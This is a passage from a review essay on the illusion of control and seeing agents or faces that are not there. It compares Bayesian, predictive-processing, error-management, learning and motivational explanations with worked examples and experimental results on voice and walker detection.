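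The illusion returns if the person presses much more often than they wait, as somebody who wants the doors to close is likely to do. Suppose the doors close promptly 80% of the time whether or not anyone presses, and this person presses 40 times and waits 10 times. The estimates are (5 + 32)/50, or 74%, with a press and (5 + 8)/20, or 65%, without. The nine-point difference comes entirely from the prior, which has more influence on the estimate for waiting because the person has waited less often. If the doors closed promptly only 20% of the time, the same habit would give 26% with a press and 35% without, and the person would conclude that pressing makes things worse. On this version, people should overestimate their control over frequent events but not over rare ones. Theories of contingency learning also predict a larger illusion when the outcome is frequent, so finding one would not distinguish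 between the two explanations.

Supporters could instead assume that people have a prior about the difference itself, a general expectation that acting helps. This would produce an illusion of control whenever people have no control, but only because the theorist assumed the bias from the start. Bayesian reasoning does not require such a prior, and one common form of it works against the illusion.

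*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) models a learner who compares two hypotheses: rewards depend only on the situation, or they also depend on what the learner does. The second hypothesis can fit more patterns of results, so it spreads its probability more thinly across them. Suppose someone wins 8 times in 10 when pressing a button and 8 times in 10 when not pressing, and begins with no idea of the rates. Bayes' rule then makes "pressing makes no difference" about 2.4 times as probable as "each has its own rate", so a learner who started from even odds ends up 71% sure of having no control. If an experimenter asked for a rating of control between 0 and 100 and the learner answered 29, that could look like an illusion of control, even though it would only reflect the remaining 29% probability.

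Dorfman and Gershman tested the model with a task in which people learned whether to press a key or hold back when they saw different coloured squares. People tend to press for anything that promises a reward, even when holding back is correct. In two experiments, with 185 and 129 participants, this tendency was stronger when people had less control over rewards. The result suggests that people keep track of how much control they have, but it gives no reason to expect that they start by overestimating it.

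### The feeling of causing an effect

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model, which Dutta (2025), in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*, traces to work by the psychologist Chris Frith and colleagues in the early 2000s. When a person decides to press a light switch, the brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it. A "forward model" in the brain uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel and look like. If the sensations match the prediction, the person feels that they did it. If the light comes on too late or in the wrong place, the feeling weakens, as experimenters have found by delaying or displacing the effects of people's movements.

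Frith and colleagues also described a comparison between the goal of an action and its result. Dutta links this comparison to the considered judgement "I caused that", and the comparison of predicted and actual sensations to the more immediate feeling of control. A goal comparison could easily produce an illusion of control, because the goal and the result match every time a dice player who wants a six throws one. The comparison does not include what would have happened if somebody else had thrown the dice. If the desired result occurs on most occasions anyway, most actions will be followed by a match. A comparator can therefore create an illusion of control without any prior, and this explanation does not require predictive processing.

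In predictive processing, the brain also weighs the match by its precision and combines it with a prior. In the Bayesian version that Dutta describes, the brain estimates the probability that one's own action caused the outcome from several cues, such as timing, bodily sensations and expectations, and gives reliable cues more weight. Suppose a person presses a key and a lamp lights up a full second later, and this delay is one tenth as probable if the key controls the lamp as if it does not. If the person's prior probability of being the cause is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the posterior odds are 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%. If the person is distracted and has only a vague idea of the delay, so that the likelihood ratio is 0.8 instead of 0.1, the posterior odds are 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. The prior has more influence because the evidence is vague, as the expectation of a friend did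 with the patch of shadow.

A simulation in Tan's (2020) engineering master's thesis, *The Effect of Prior Knowledge on the Sense of Agency*, shows that a prior can either improve or distort the sense of agency. It is a simplified version of the moving rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that they control an artificial hand. A simulated agent applied a force and had to find out which of three moving objects responded to it, given the prior knowledge that one of them did. In clear conditions, this prior generally improved the agent's sense of agency. In ambiguous conditions, it usually led the agent to attribute control to the wrong object, although it helped in one noisy condition that was slightly less ambiguous. Because the agent did control one of the objects, the simulation reproduces misplaced control but does not test whether someone who controls nothing would come to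 feel in control.

The theory implies that noisy feedback gives the prior more influence. The claim that people have a strong prior for being the cause is an added assumption, though a reasonable one, because the events that immediately follow a person's movements are often effects of them. Extending the account to lotteries requires a further assumption, because a player who picks six numbers has no forward model of which balls will come up and so no sensory prediction to compare with the draw. At most, the player can compare the result with the goal after the draw, which would explain a belief about past wins better than confidence before the draw.

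### Why active inference is said to imply optimism

Active inference treats preferences as predictions that organisms act to fulfil. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) gives the example of a person who predicts that they are drinking coffee when they are not. This produces a prediction error, and they look for coffee until the error disappears.

Friston and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of decisions in *The anatomy of choice* (2013). They assume that an agent expects to act in ways that bring about its preferred outcomes. Its main equation gives every plan a value:

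value of a plan = −(divergence between the outcomes the plan would bring and the preferred outcomes)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to e^(precision × value), where precision is the agent's confidence in its plans.

Suppose a player "prefers" winning in the sense of expecting to win 80% of the time. Pressing a button brings a win 60% of the time and waiting brings one 30% of the time. The divergence from the preferred outcomes is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.10 for pressing and, by the same formula, 0.58 for waiting. With a precision of 1, the player presses 62% of the time. With a precision of 4, this rises to 87%. The player also estimates their own precision, which is higher when their goals are within reach.

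The optimism comes from a second use of the same value. When the agent works out what situation it is in, it adds the value of each situation to the evidence:

log belief in a situation = log likelihood + log prior + precision × value of the situation + a constant

An agent that expects a good outcome can infer that its circumstances allow one. Suppose the player has decided to press but does not know whether the button is connected or dead. The chance of winning is 60% if it is connected and 30% if it is dead. The evidence and the prior favour neither possibility. The extra term alone makes the player 62% sure that the button is connected at a precision of 1, and 87% sure at a precision of 4.

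The optimism follows mathematically from the assumptions, but it is not specific to control. A generous machine that pays out 60% of the time whatever the player does has the same value to someone about to press as a working button, so the equation gives both possibilities the same advantage over a dead button. It predicts that the player will expect to win, but not whether they will credit their own press. To explain an illusion of control, supporters must also assume that the player considers "my press works" and neglects "the machine is generous".

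The equation also conflicts with the prediction that importance alone does not make a hypothesis more probable. If the player wants to win more, and the preferred win rate rises from 80% to 95%, belief that the button is connected rises from 62% to 72% at the same precision. By the same reasoning, a hiker who dreads bears should be slower to conclude that a shape is a bear. Supporters cannot claim as a distinctive prediction that belief does not depend on importance while also using this equation to explain optimism, unless they say which kinds of judgement the prediction and the equation each apply to.

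The idea that the brain corrects its errors does not imply that preferences are predictions. Theorists add that assumption, and some philosophers object that a desire is not a belief. Fisher and Hohwy accept the assumption but deny that it amounts to optimism. They consider all inference in this framework "wishful" in the neutral sense that agents look for the observations they expect, and a person can expect doom and look for signs of it. The optimism bias that psychologists study is the narrower tendency to overestimate the likelihood of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones, as when couples put the divorce rate at 10% although it is about 50%.

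Fisher and Hohwy explain this bias by adding to wishful inference a belief that missing an opportunity is worse than trying and failing. They also propose a deeper source for it. Living things continually lose the conditions they need and have to restore them, so an agent that goes on existing must believe, at the top of its hierarchy, that the world offers opportunities to do so. They present this as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn, and they grant that the behaviour might have other causes. The hypothesis does not by itself explain any particular illusion, since a gambler who must believe that the world can sustain them need not believe that blowing on dice helps.

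Fisher and Hohwy also argue that reality limits wishful inference. If there is no coffee in the house, the prediction error remains, however strong the wish for it. Biases should therefore last longest where evidence seldom contradicts them, and where people choose evidence that confirms them. Lottery players lose often, but those who expect to win eventually can keep that expectation through any number of losses.

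### Learning how much control one has

Evidence about control differs from the evidence in a noisy picture because the learner produces much of it. Pitliya and Murphy (2023), in *A Model of Agential Learning Using Active Inference*, apply active inference to how people form beliefs about how much control they have. They argue that earlier associative, statistical and Bayesian models are too limited, and simulate an agent whose perception, learning and action all follow from one framework.

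An active inference agent creates its own record of presses and outcomes, whereas models that only learn take that record as given. Active inference agents commonly learn by adding observations to imagined counts, as the clicking player did. They choose actions partly to obtain what they prefer and partly to reduce their uncertainty. If preference dominates, an agent at the lift will press nearly every time and may end up with the record of 40 presses and 10 waits that gave nine points of false control. If reducing uncertainty dominates, it might press 25 times and wait 25 times. Both estimates are then (5 + 20)/35, or 71%, and the illusion disappears.

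Active inference therefore explains the illusion more specifically than general optimism does. People who want an outcome act to get it, and by acting they lose the chance to see that it would have happened anyway. But the explanation depends on how strongly the theorist makes the simulated agent prefer the outcome, how curious the agent is and what it believes at the start. A simulation can show that some combination of these settings produces humanlike judgements, but showing that people have that combination requires measuring their preferences and curiosity separately and using them to predict how much control each person will report.

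### Does moving require the brain to be wrong?

In the philosophy paper *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese argues that if active inference is correct, the brain must misrepresent something whenever a person moves. This seems to make errors about control inevitable.

In active inference, the brain does not send the muscles a command in the usual sense. It predicts the sensations that the movement would produce, and reflexes move the body until the prediction is true. Suppose someone wants to move their hand 10 cm to pick up a pencil. The brain predicts a hand at 10 cm while the senses report one at 0. If the prediction has a precision of 1 and the senses a precision of 4, the combined estimate is 2 cm, and the intention has nearly gone. To preserve it, the brain must turn down the weight of the report that the hand is still. At a sensory precision of 0.25, the estimate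 is 8 cm, and the reflexes can carry out the movement. (The separate error signals that drive the reflexes have to stay strong.)

The senses have not become less reliable, so the brain is underestimating their precision. Wiese argues that this error is useful in itself, because the person could not move if the brain corrected it. By contrast, a convex car mirror makes other cars look further away only as a side effect of giving a wider view, and drivers would be better off without this distortion. Correcting the estimate of sensory precision and compensating with a more confident prediction would cause worse errors, according to simulations by Brown and colleagues that Wiese cites. The simulated agent wrongly inferred that an outside force was pushing against it.

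Wiese's claim depends on active inference being true, and the evidence for that comes mostly from how movement dulls sensation. People asked to match a push on their finger press too hard when they use another finger, but not when they control a robot with a joystick. The comparator model says they press too hard because sensations the brain has predicted feel weaker, whereas active inference attributes the error to the lowered sensory precision. Wiese favours active inference partly because an experimenter's touch, which the forward model cannot predict, also feels weaker while a person is moving.

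In 1999 Blakemore and colleagues found that people could tickle themselves more effectively when a robot delayed or altered the touch, as the comparator model predicts. But when Van Doorn and colleagues altered the touch without participants noticing, it became no more ticklish. This favours an explanation based on attention, which predictive processing understands in terms of precision. Active inference then has to explain why people in the earlier study could move and feel the tickle at once, and Wiese concedes that the proposed explanation may need further validation.

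Even if Wiese is right, the argument does not explain the illusion of control. The brain misjudges the reliability of a bodily signal just before a movement, but a person can make that error and still judge their control over the world accurately. The prediction that the hand is moving also comes true because it moves the hand, whereas a gambler's prediction of a six has no effect on the dice.

The measurable consequences are actually underestimates of one's own influence. People who press too hard in the matching task underestimate the force they produce, and Brown and colleagues' simulated agent attributed its own effect to something outside it. Wiese's argument does answer one general objection to useful illusions, that a brain could never do better by representing something falsely. But whether people do better by overestimating their control depends on what the overestimate leads them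 to do, and a gambler who keeps playing because of it is worse off.

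## Rival explanations of the same errors

The idea that an error can be useful does not depend on active inference, and researchers had already used it to explain why people see agents that are not there and overestimate their control. Other explanations appeal to the way the brain recognizes faces, ordinary learning, people's wish to feel competent, or real coincidences that people are right to notice.

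### When one mistake costs more than the other

Guthrie's theory of religion, which inspired HADD, is based on this idea. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), he argues that the world is ambiguous and that people bet on the interpretation that matters most, usually a living thing and especially a human. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses little, but one who mistakes a bear for a boulder may die. Guthrie sees the same strategy in horses that shy at blowing paper and cats that chase fluttering leaves. In his theory, belief in gods comes from attributing human qualities to the world at large.

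In 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett extended this work from humans to all agents, as Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) recount in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*. He reasoned that early humans also had to notice predators and prey, and proposed that people have a hypersensitive agency detection device (HADD). Once the device has registered an agent, the person uses their ability to reason about other minds to attribute beliefs and intentions to it. False alarms therefore encourage belief in spirits but are not enough to produce it.

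Andersen objected that nobody had specified how the device works, but the reasoning about costs behind it has an exact form. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, present it as error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours a bias towards whichever error has cost less over evolutionary history. They start from a rule in signal detection theory. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, an observer should answer "yes" whenever

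likelihood ratio > (prior odds against) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose someone walking at dusk sees a long, thin shape on the path. One such shape in ten is a snake and the rest are sticks, so the prior odds against a snake are 9 to 1. If both errors are equally harmful, the walker should step back only when the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that shape if it is a snake divided by the probability if it is a stick, exceeds 9. If mistaking a snake for a stick is 20 times as harmful as mistaking a stick for a snake, the threshold falls to 9/20, or 0.45. The walker should then step back even from a shape that is twice as probable if it is a stick, because its likelihood ratio is 0.5.

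If the walker sees 1,000 such shapes in poor light, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, the equal-cost threshold produces about 96 misses and 3 false alarms, while the threshold of 0.45 produces about 10 misses and 556 false alarms. Counting one false alarm as one unit of cost, the total cost falls from about 1,913 units to 750, even though the number of errors rises almost sixfold.

A miss that is harmful enough can justify a very high rate of false alarms. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) imagines someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Someone who runs from noises just above this threshold will be wrong about 99 times in 100, but running is still sensible.

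The rule can also favour "no". Haselton and Nettle point out that an animal should be biased against detecting snakes that are rare and not very dangerous.

As with the criterion c, a high prior can have the same effect as a miss that is much worse than a false alarm. Someone who puts the probability of a snake at 0.69, and for whom both errors are equally bad, has the same threshold as the walker, 0.45. The two will give the same answer to every shape but hold different beliefs. After seeing a shape with a ratio of 0.5, the walker thinks there is a 5% chance of a snake, and the person with the high prior thinks there is a 53% chance. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to ask how probable a snake is, or vary how bad each error is while keeping the number of snakes constant.

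The best argument for the cost-based explanation is that it assumes little. A miss and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, and Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, found the same logic in research on foraging animals, the immune system, aviation and relations between states. The difference need not be large. With even prior odds, a miss that does one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.67.

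### Acting as if, and believing

The rule shows which action is best, but people can take that action without seeing or believing anything false. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives the example of a bet in which Ryan has a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and otherwise loses a dollar. Ryan will probably lose but accepts, knowing the exact odds. Haselton and Nettle avoid the problem by defining belief broadly, as behaving or reasoning as if something were true. Under that definition, error management theory can explain why someone flees from a boulder without explaining why the boulder looks like a bear.

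To explain the appearance, supporters need a reason why evolution would distort the belief instead of leaving it accurate and making the behaviour cautious. Johnson and colleagues offer several. People often cannot track how likely and how harmful each error is, and calculating the best action on the spot takes effort. A built-in bias may be faster, use fewer resources and evolve more easily from existing brain mechanisms. These reasons are plausible, but they only describe what evolution might have done.

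Even a built-in bias might have limited effects. Efferson and colleagues modelled people who sometimes misread evidence for "stick" as evidence for "snake" without knowing it. Unless this bias was strong, their beliefs still moved towards the truth on average as evidence accumulated. By contrast, making one kind of error more harmful than the other had a considerable effect on choices, whether or not beliefs were biased.

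Evolution can also reduce harmful errors by improving the senses. A model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* weights the harm from each of the two errors by how often that error could occur. The best bias depends on the difference between the weighted harms, while the best investment in telling signal from noise depends on their sum. An animal for which both errors are very harmful should therefore develop sharper senses and little bias.

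Fox (2024) suggests that people inherit an ability to judge which error has worse consequences, rather than the bias itself, and that experience and culture then determine the bias. If so, the bias should change when people learn that the consequences have changed, whereas a fixed inherited bias should persist.

The cost-based explanation and predictive processing can also both be true. The first could explain the origin of an inborn prior for agents, such as the one Asprem proposed, and the second could explain how that prior affects what people see.

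### Why the best estimate of control might be too high

Haselton and Nettle apply the same reasoning to the illusion of control and, like Harris and Osman, treat underestimating one's control as the more harmful error. They predict that people will be "paranoid" about their surroundings and optimistic about themselves. They cite evidence that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident as drivers but not as passengers.

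Like the argument about snakes, this one explains actions better than beliefs. Gossner and Steiner's economic model fills this gap by deriving a false belief about control from the losses that errors cause. In their model, a person's choices matter either a great deal or little, and the person estimates the probability that they matter a great deal. The person stores this estimate in memory, which adds a random error, and learns only later which options are available.

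A memory error matters only if it changes which option a person picks. The less people think their choices matter, the closer in value their options seem, and the more easily a small error changes which one looks best. Underestimating one's control therefore does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. Since memory errors are unavoidable, people do best to store a slightly high estimate of their control.

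Suppose, in Gossner and Steiner's formula, that choices matter three times as much for the first type as for the second, and that the part of each option's value that both types share varies as much as the part specific to the second type. If the true probability of being the first type is 0.5, the average loss from remembering it as 0.3 is about 1.9 times the average loss from remembering it as 0.7.

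The person in this model gets no pleasure from feeling in control, so the illusion helps only by improving decisions. However, the direction of the bias depends on which decisions the theorist assumes people face. The same method implies that people should overestimate small probabilities in one environment and underestimate them in another. The model also concerns people's general influence over their lives, not the belief that a particular disconnected button works.

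### Detectors that accept any rough face

Pareidolia may occur because the brain contains face detectors that respond to anything with roughly the right layout. This would require neither an expectation nor a calculation of which mistake would be worse. *Gender differences in face pareidolia* (Wang and Yang, 2025) describes the layout as a T shape formed by the positions of the eyes and mouth. A detector that responds to this shape and ignores size, colour and material will respond to a power socket for the same reason it responds to a face.

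This idea accounts well for the grinning car, the hardest case for predictive processing. A detector that registers only the layout is unaffected by the driver's expectations or by the evidence of metal and glass, and other parts of the brain can identify the car at the same time. Such a detector is also useful because real faces vary in colour, lighting and expression, and one that required a precise match would miss many of them. Speed may matter too. Wang and Yang report that people can detect a face in less than 50 milliseconds.

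If the explanation is correct, pareidolia should depend mostly on the picture. Blurring a photograph of a socket preserves its coarse layout, so the illusion of a face should remain largely intact, while turning the photograph upside down should weaken the illusion. Telling people to expect faces should make little difference to what they see, although it may change how readily they report a face.

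Wang and Yang's own study suggests that such reporting habits matter. They asked 70 students to describe face-like objects and then to rate how much objects looked like faces. Women gave higher ratings than men but did not mention faces significantly more often in their descriptions. Wang and Yang attribute this to women using more relaxed criteria. Students who were better at matching blurred faces did not give higher ratings. This is only weak evidence against broad detectors, because telling blurred faces apart is a different skill from noticing a face-like layout.

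Broad tuning is compatible with the other theories. Wang and Yang say that the benefit of finding faces quickly outweighs the harm of mistaking objects for them, so the detectors could be broad because missing a face is worse than seeing one that isn't there. Supporters of predictive processing could also treat a detector's response as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Broad tuning is a rival to predictive processing only when combined with the claim that expectation adds little to what people see.

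### Learning from coincidences

Psychologists who study learning explain the illusion of control as an ordinary result of linking causes with effects. They compare people's judgements with the contingency, ΔP. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021) used a typical task in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*. Participants saw the records of imaginary patients in blocks of nine:

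| | Patient recovers | Patient does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Drug given | 4 | 2 |
| Drug not given | 2 | 1 |

ΔP = 4/6 − 2/3 = 0

Even when a drug does nothing, some patients will take it and recover, and the number who do depends on how common taking the drug and recovering are. If each occurs in two thirds of cases, they coincide in four cases in nine, but if each occurs in one third, they coincide in only one in nine. Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013), in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, give this as the reason why frequent outcomes and frequent action both increase the illusion.

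One possibility that Orgaz and colleagues mention is that people see a false link in coincidences because they give extra weight to cases in which the action and the outcome both occur. If someone counts these cases twice, the recovery rate with the drug becomes 8/10, and the drug appears to help by 13 percentage points. But double counting does not explain why the illusion should grow when outcomes become very frequent. If nine patients in ten recovered with or without the drug, double counting would add only 5 points.

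The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 as a theory of conditioning, does explain it. The learner links every cue that is present to the outcome and changes these links after each case:

change in link = learning rate × (actual outcome − outcome expected from all the cues present)

The outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The two cues are the drug and the situation itself (the clinic, the illness), which is always there. In the table below, a doctor sees six patients, each cue's link to the outcome starts at zero, and the learning rate is 0.2.

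| Case | Expected | Error | Link to drug | Link to situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, recovers | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Drug, recovers | 0.40 | +0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| No drug, recovers | 0.32 | +0.68 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Drug, does not recover | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Drug, recovers | 0.47 | +0.53 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| No drug, does not recover | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The drug gets some of the credit whenever a patient takes it and recovers, even though patients recover equally often without it. Recoveries without the drug strengthen only the link to the situation, so the false link to the drug fades. Eventually the doctor expects a recovery rate of two thirds from the situation alone, and the drug adds nothing to the prediction. Averaged over many random orders of such cases, the link to the drug peaks at about 0.24 after eight patients, then falls to 0.11 after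 36 and 0.02 after 90. If only a third of patients recover, the peak is 0.12. If two thirds recover but the doctor gives the drug to only a third, the peak is 0.14. From this rise and fall, Moreno-Fernández and colleagues predicted that people who stop collecting information early should have stronger illusions.

A person who learns by this rule corrects prediction errors, as the brain does in predictive processing, but has no explicit prior or estimate of precision. The learning rate stays at 0.2, whereas the clicking player with a beta prior gave each new click less weight than the one before. The two approaches also give different results for rare outcomes. The lift user who pressed 40 times and waited 10 times would conclude that pressing makes things worse if they used the prior, but would develop a weak belief that it helps under the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

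The learning account's greatest strength is its breadth. The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons given food every 15 seconds, whatever they did, developed rituals such as walking in circles. He proposed that the food strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing when the food arrived. The account does not require the learner to think highly of itself or to have any view about how much control it has.

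### Wanting to be in control

Clinical and social psychologists have often explained the illusion of control as a way of protecting self-esteem. People like to think of themselves as competent, so they take credit for good outcomes. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown grouped the illusion with two other "positive illusions", an inflated view of oneself and unrealistic optimism, and argued that all three help people persevere. Haselton and Nettle cite research on men with HIV whose unrealistic beliefs about controlling the disease encouraged them to look after their health.

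The best argument for a motivational theory is that feeling in control does people good. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience* (Buetti and Lleras, 2012) reviews research in which people who felt some control over electric shocks or loud noises were less anxious while waiting for them, and did better on puzzles after stressful events. Findings conflict on whether this feeling also makes the shocks or noises themselves less unpleasant. Some of the evidence concerns real control. For example, rats that could turn a wheel to stop a shock coped better with stress a week later, but this does not show that a false belief in control would have helped them.

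A benefit also does not explain how the belief arises, since people would benefit from many comforting beliefs that they do not hold. Orgaz and colleagues list cases in which the illusion occurs even though self-esteem is not at risk, as when people ask someone else to roll the dice for them, or hear that somebody took a fake medicine and felt better. Guthrie similarly objects to the idea that people see humans everywhere for comfort, because much of what they see, such as a figure in an alley, is frightening.

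Other researchers argue that people want order more than praise, so when they lose control over one part of their lives, they look for patterns or powerful agents elsewhere to make the world seem less random. Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky tested this idea in well-known experiments. Maij and colleagues cite research in which people attributed more human qualities to nonhuman things when they were made to feel less in control, lonelier or more uncertain. This explanation can account for frightening illusions, since a hostile spirit may be easier to bear than pure chance. It applies to seeing patterns as well as to the illusion of control, which makes it one of the few rivals as broad as predictive processing.

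Willard and Russell-Wilks's *Belief as explanation* (2025) proposes a different kind of motive, the desire to explain. They argue that people who cannot find a simpler cause for something important, such as a drought, explain it by the thoughts and wishes of an invisible mind. They regard this as slow, deliberate reasoning that does not depend on misperceptions such as mishearing a rustle in the bushes. They want their theory to replace HADD, which they say has gained no supporting evidence in almost 30 years. Their theory can explain why people stop attributing the weather to gods once science offers another explanation. It does not explain pareidolia, because people who see a face in a power socket are not trying to explain the socket.

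### Noticing accidental correlations

Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, suggest that people who feel in control of chance events may have judged the evidence well, whereas all the explanations above assume they misjudged it. Even if an experimenter programs a light to come on at random, in a short session it will often, by chance, come on more frequently after a key press than without one. A person who is highly sensitive to such differences will feel some control without having an inflated belief in their own abilities.

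Suppose the light has a 50% chance of coming on in each of 20 trials, whether or not the participant presses the key, and the participant presses it in ten of them. In about one session in four, the light will come on at least 20 percentage points more often with a press than without one. Participants who then say that the key affects the light are wrong, but their answer reflects a real difference in the trials they saw.

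The accidental difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so across many people the errors should cancel out. An average illusion could still appear on a scale from 0 to 100, because participants who saw a negative difference can only answer 0. If everyone else reported the difference they saw, the average rating would be about 9 after 20 trials and 4 after 100. Average ratings much higher than these would need another explanation.

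The explanation also fails wherever the experimenter prevents accidental correlations. In Moreno-Fernández and colleagues' task, ΔP is exactly zero in every block of nine patients, so someone who kept an accurate record to the end of a block would see no difference between patients who took the drug and patients who didn't. If people still rate the drug as effective, they are not responding to an accidental correlation in the full set of records, although they might be reacting to a lucky run at the beginning.

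The same reasoning applies to seeing faces in noise. Random dots occasionally form something like two eyes above a mouth, and a person who reports a face in that image may have noticed a real resemblance.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares each explanation's predictions, with predictive processing in the first row. Some predictions are inferred from the logic of the explanation rather than taken from its supporters' writing. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

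| Explanation | Expectation | Noise | Threat | Outcome frequency | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | More errors of the expected kind | Expectation has more influence | No effect unless it changes the prior | Larger illusion for frequent outcomes if people mostly act; reversed for rare ones | Errors shrink as evidence accumulates |
| Costs of errors | More errors of the expected kind | More errors of the cheaper kind | More false alarms about dangerous things | – | Bias persists if inherited, changes if learned |
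| Broad detectors | Little effect on what people see | Errors persist while the layout survives | No effect | – | Errors persist |
| Contingency learning | – | – | No effect | Larger illusion for frequent outcomes | Illusion forms early, then fades |
| Motivation | – | – | More errors when people feel they lack control | Illusion depends on how much people want the outcome | Illusion lasts as long as the need does |
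| Sensitive observer | No effect | More accidental patterns to notice | No effect | Largest when the outcome occurs about half the time | Illusion shrinks as coincidences average out |

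## Do expectations make people see what is not there?

Predictive processing implies that people who expect a face, a voice or a person will more often report one that is not there, especially when the input is poor. Researchers test this by changing what participants expect while keeping the pictures or sounds the same. In several such experiments, false alarms rose with expectation. It is much harder to show that the participants saw or heard something different and were not just readier to say "yes".

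### Beings in a virtual forest

Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019), in *Agency detection in predictive minds*, ran a version of the experiment that Andersen had proposed. Participants explored a forest in virtual reality and reported every being they detected, although the forest contained none. The researchers told one group that many beings lived there and that the chance of detecting at least one was 95%, and told the other group that the chance was 5%. Everyone explored the forest once in clear weather and once in dense mist. The group that expected beings reported far more. Mist also increased the reports, but much less than expectation did.

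The direction of both effects fits the theory. But the forest contained no real beings, so there were no hits from which to calculate sensitivity or response bias. Participants told that beings are almost certain to appear may also press the button to avoid seeming inattentive.

Everyone in the forest experiment was looking for beings, so it could not show whether expectation works the same way for things that are not agents. An older experiment suggests that it does. In *Seeing Jesus in Toast*, Liu and colleagues (2014) trained people to find faces in noisy images, then showed them pure noise and told them that half of the images contained a face. Participants reported a face in 34% of the images, and when the researchers did the same with letters, people reported a letter in 38%. If people were especially ready to see agents, they should have reported more false faces than false letters.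 The exact rates probably depend on the participants and the training, since Lhotka and colleagues recorded a low false-alarm rate on the same task.

### Voices and walkers in noise

Szymanek, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection*, used recordings with and without a voice, so they could measure both sensitivity and bias. Blindfolded participants listened to 120 five-second recordings of a forest at night. Half of the recordings contained a man's voice saying an invented word, and the researchers added white noise to half of them. They told one group that 75% of the recordings contained a voice and the other group that 25% did. The analysis included 104 people and excluded 12 who had guessed the study's purpose by the halfway point.

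In the noisy recordings, the group told to expect voices 75% of the time reported a voice in 20% of the recordings that had none, and the group told to expect them 25% of the time did so in 8%. In the recordings without white noise, the rates were 13% and 7%. Low expectations also made people overlook real voices. In the noisy recordings, the 25% group missed 39% of the voices and the 75% group missed 26%. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity.

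We can calculate from these counts how large the effect should have been. Sensitivity (d′) in the noisy recordings was about 1.6. The table compares the participants with an ideal observer of the same sensitivity who believed the instruction completely.

| Noisy recordings | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Participants told 75% | 20% | 26% |
| Ideal observer with a prior of 0.75 | 46% | 7% |
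| Participants told 25% | 8% | 39% |
| Ideal observer with a prior of 0.25 | 7% | 46% |

Participants told that 25% of the recordings contained a voice answered much as the ideal observer would. Given a figure of 75%, the ideal observer would have reported a voice in almost half of the empty recordings, but participants told 75% did so in only a fifth.

The two groups' values of c differed by about 0.45, but would have differed by 1.4 if people had fully believed the instructions. The observed difference corresponds to priors of about 0.59 and 0.41, as if people had moved the stated percentages most of the way towards 50%. In the clear recordings, where sensitivity was about 2.8, the difference in c was half as large but corresponds to almost the same priors, 0.58 and 0.42. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they are consistent with the theory that a prior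 of a given strength has more influence when the evidence is worse.

In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) used the same method to study vision. In half of their two-second animations, 12 white dots marked the joints of a walking person. In the other half, the same dots moved from scrambled positions and formed no figure. Another 24 to 192 moving dots served as noise. The researchers told 74 people that either 75% or 25% of the animations showed a walker, although 50% did.

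The group told 75% had the lower c, meaning they were readier to answer "yes", at every noise level. The difference between the groups was 0.27 with the least noise and 0.53 with the most. Here too, an ideal observer would have changed more than the participants did. With 20 walkers and 20 scrambled figures at each level, the study's method cannot produce a d′ above about 4. Since d′ fell by at least 2.1 between the lowest and the highest noise, it was at most 1.9 with the most noise. At that d′, ideal observers with priors of 0.75 and 0.25 should differ in c by more than 1.1, over twice the difference found.

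One reason for the shortfall may be that people doubted the instructions. Some participants in the voice experiment said they were hearing more or fewer voices than the researchers had announced. Someone who treated the announced rate of 75% like 20 earlier recordings, 15 of them with a voice, and then heard 20 clear recordings, 10 of them with a voice, would expect a voice about 63% of the time (25 in 40). But a person who learns this way should trust the instruction less and less, and the effect did not fade in either experiment. In the voice experiment, the influence of expectation depended more strongly on noise in the second half than in the first. In the walker experiment, the overall difference between the groups was significant only in the second half. The researchers had repeated the instruction during the break, which may explain this.

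### Three awkward results

Noise made people in the walker experiment say "no" more often, whatever they expected. Between the lowest and the highest noise, the criterion c rose by about 0.5 in the group told 75% and by about 0.8 in the group told 25%. An ideal observer with a prior of 0.75 would have moved towards "yes" as the evidence got worse. Similarly, in the voice experiment, the group told 75% said "yes" to 54% of the clear recordings and 47% of the noisy ones, although the researchers had predicted a stronger bias towards "yes" in the noise.

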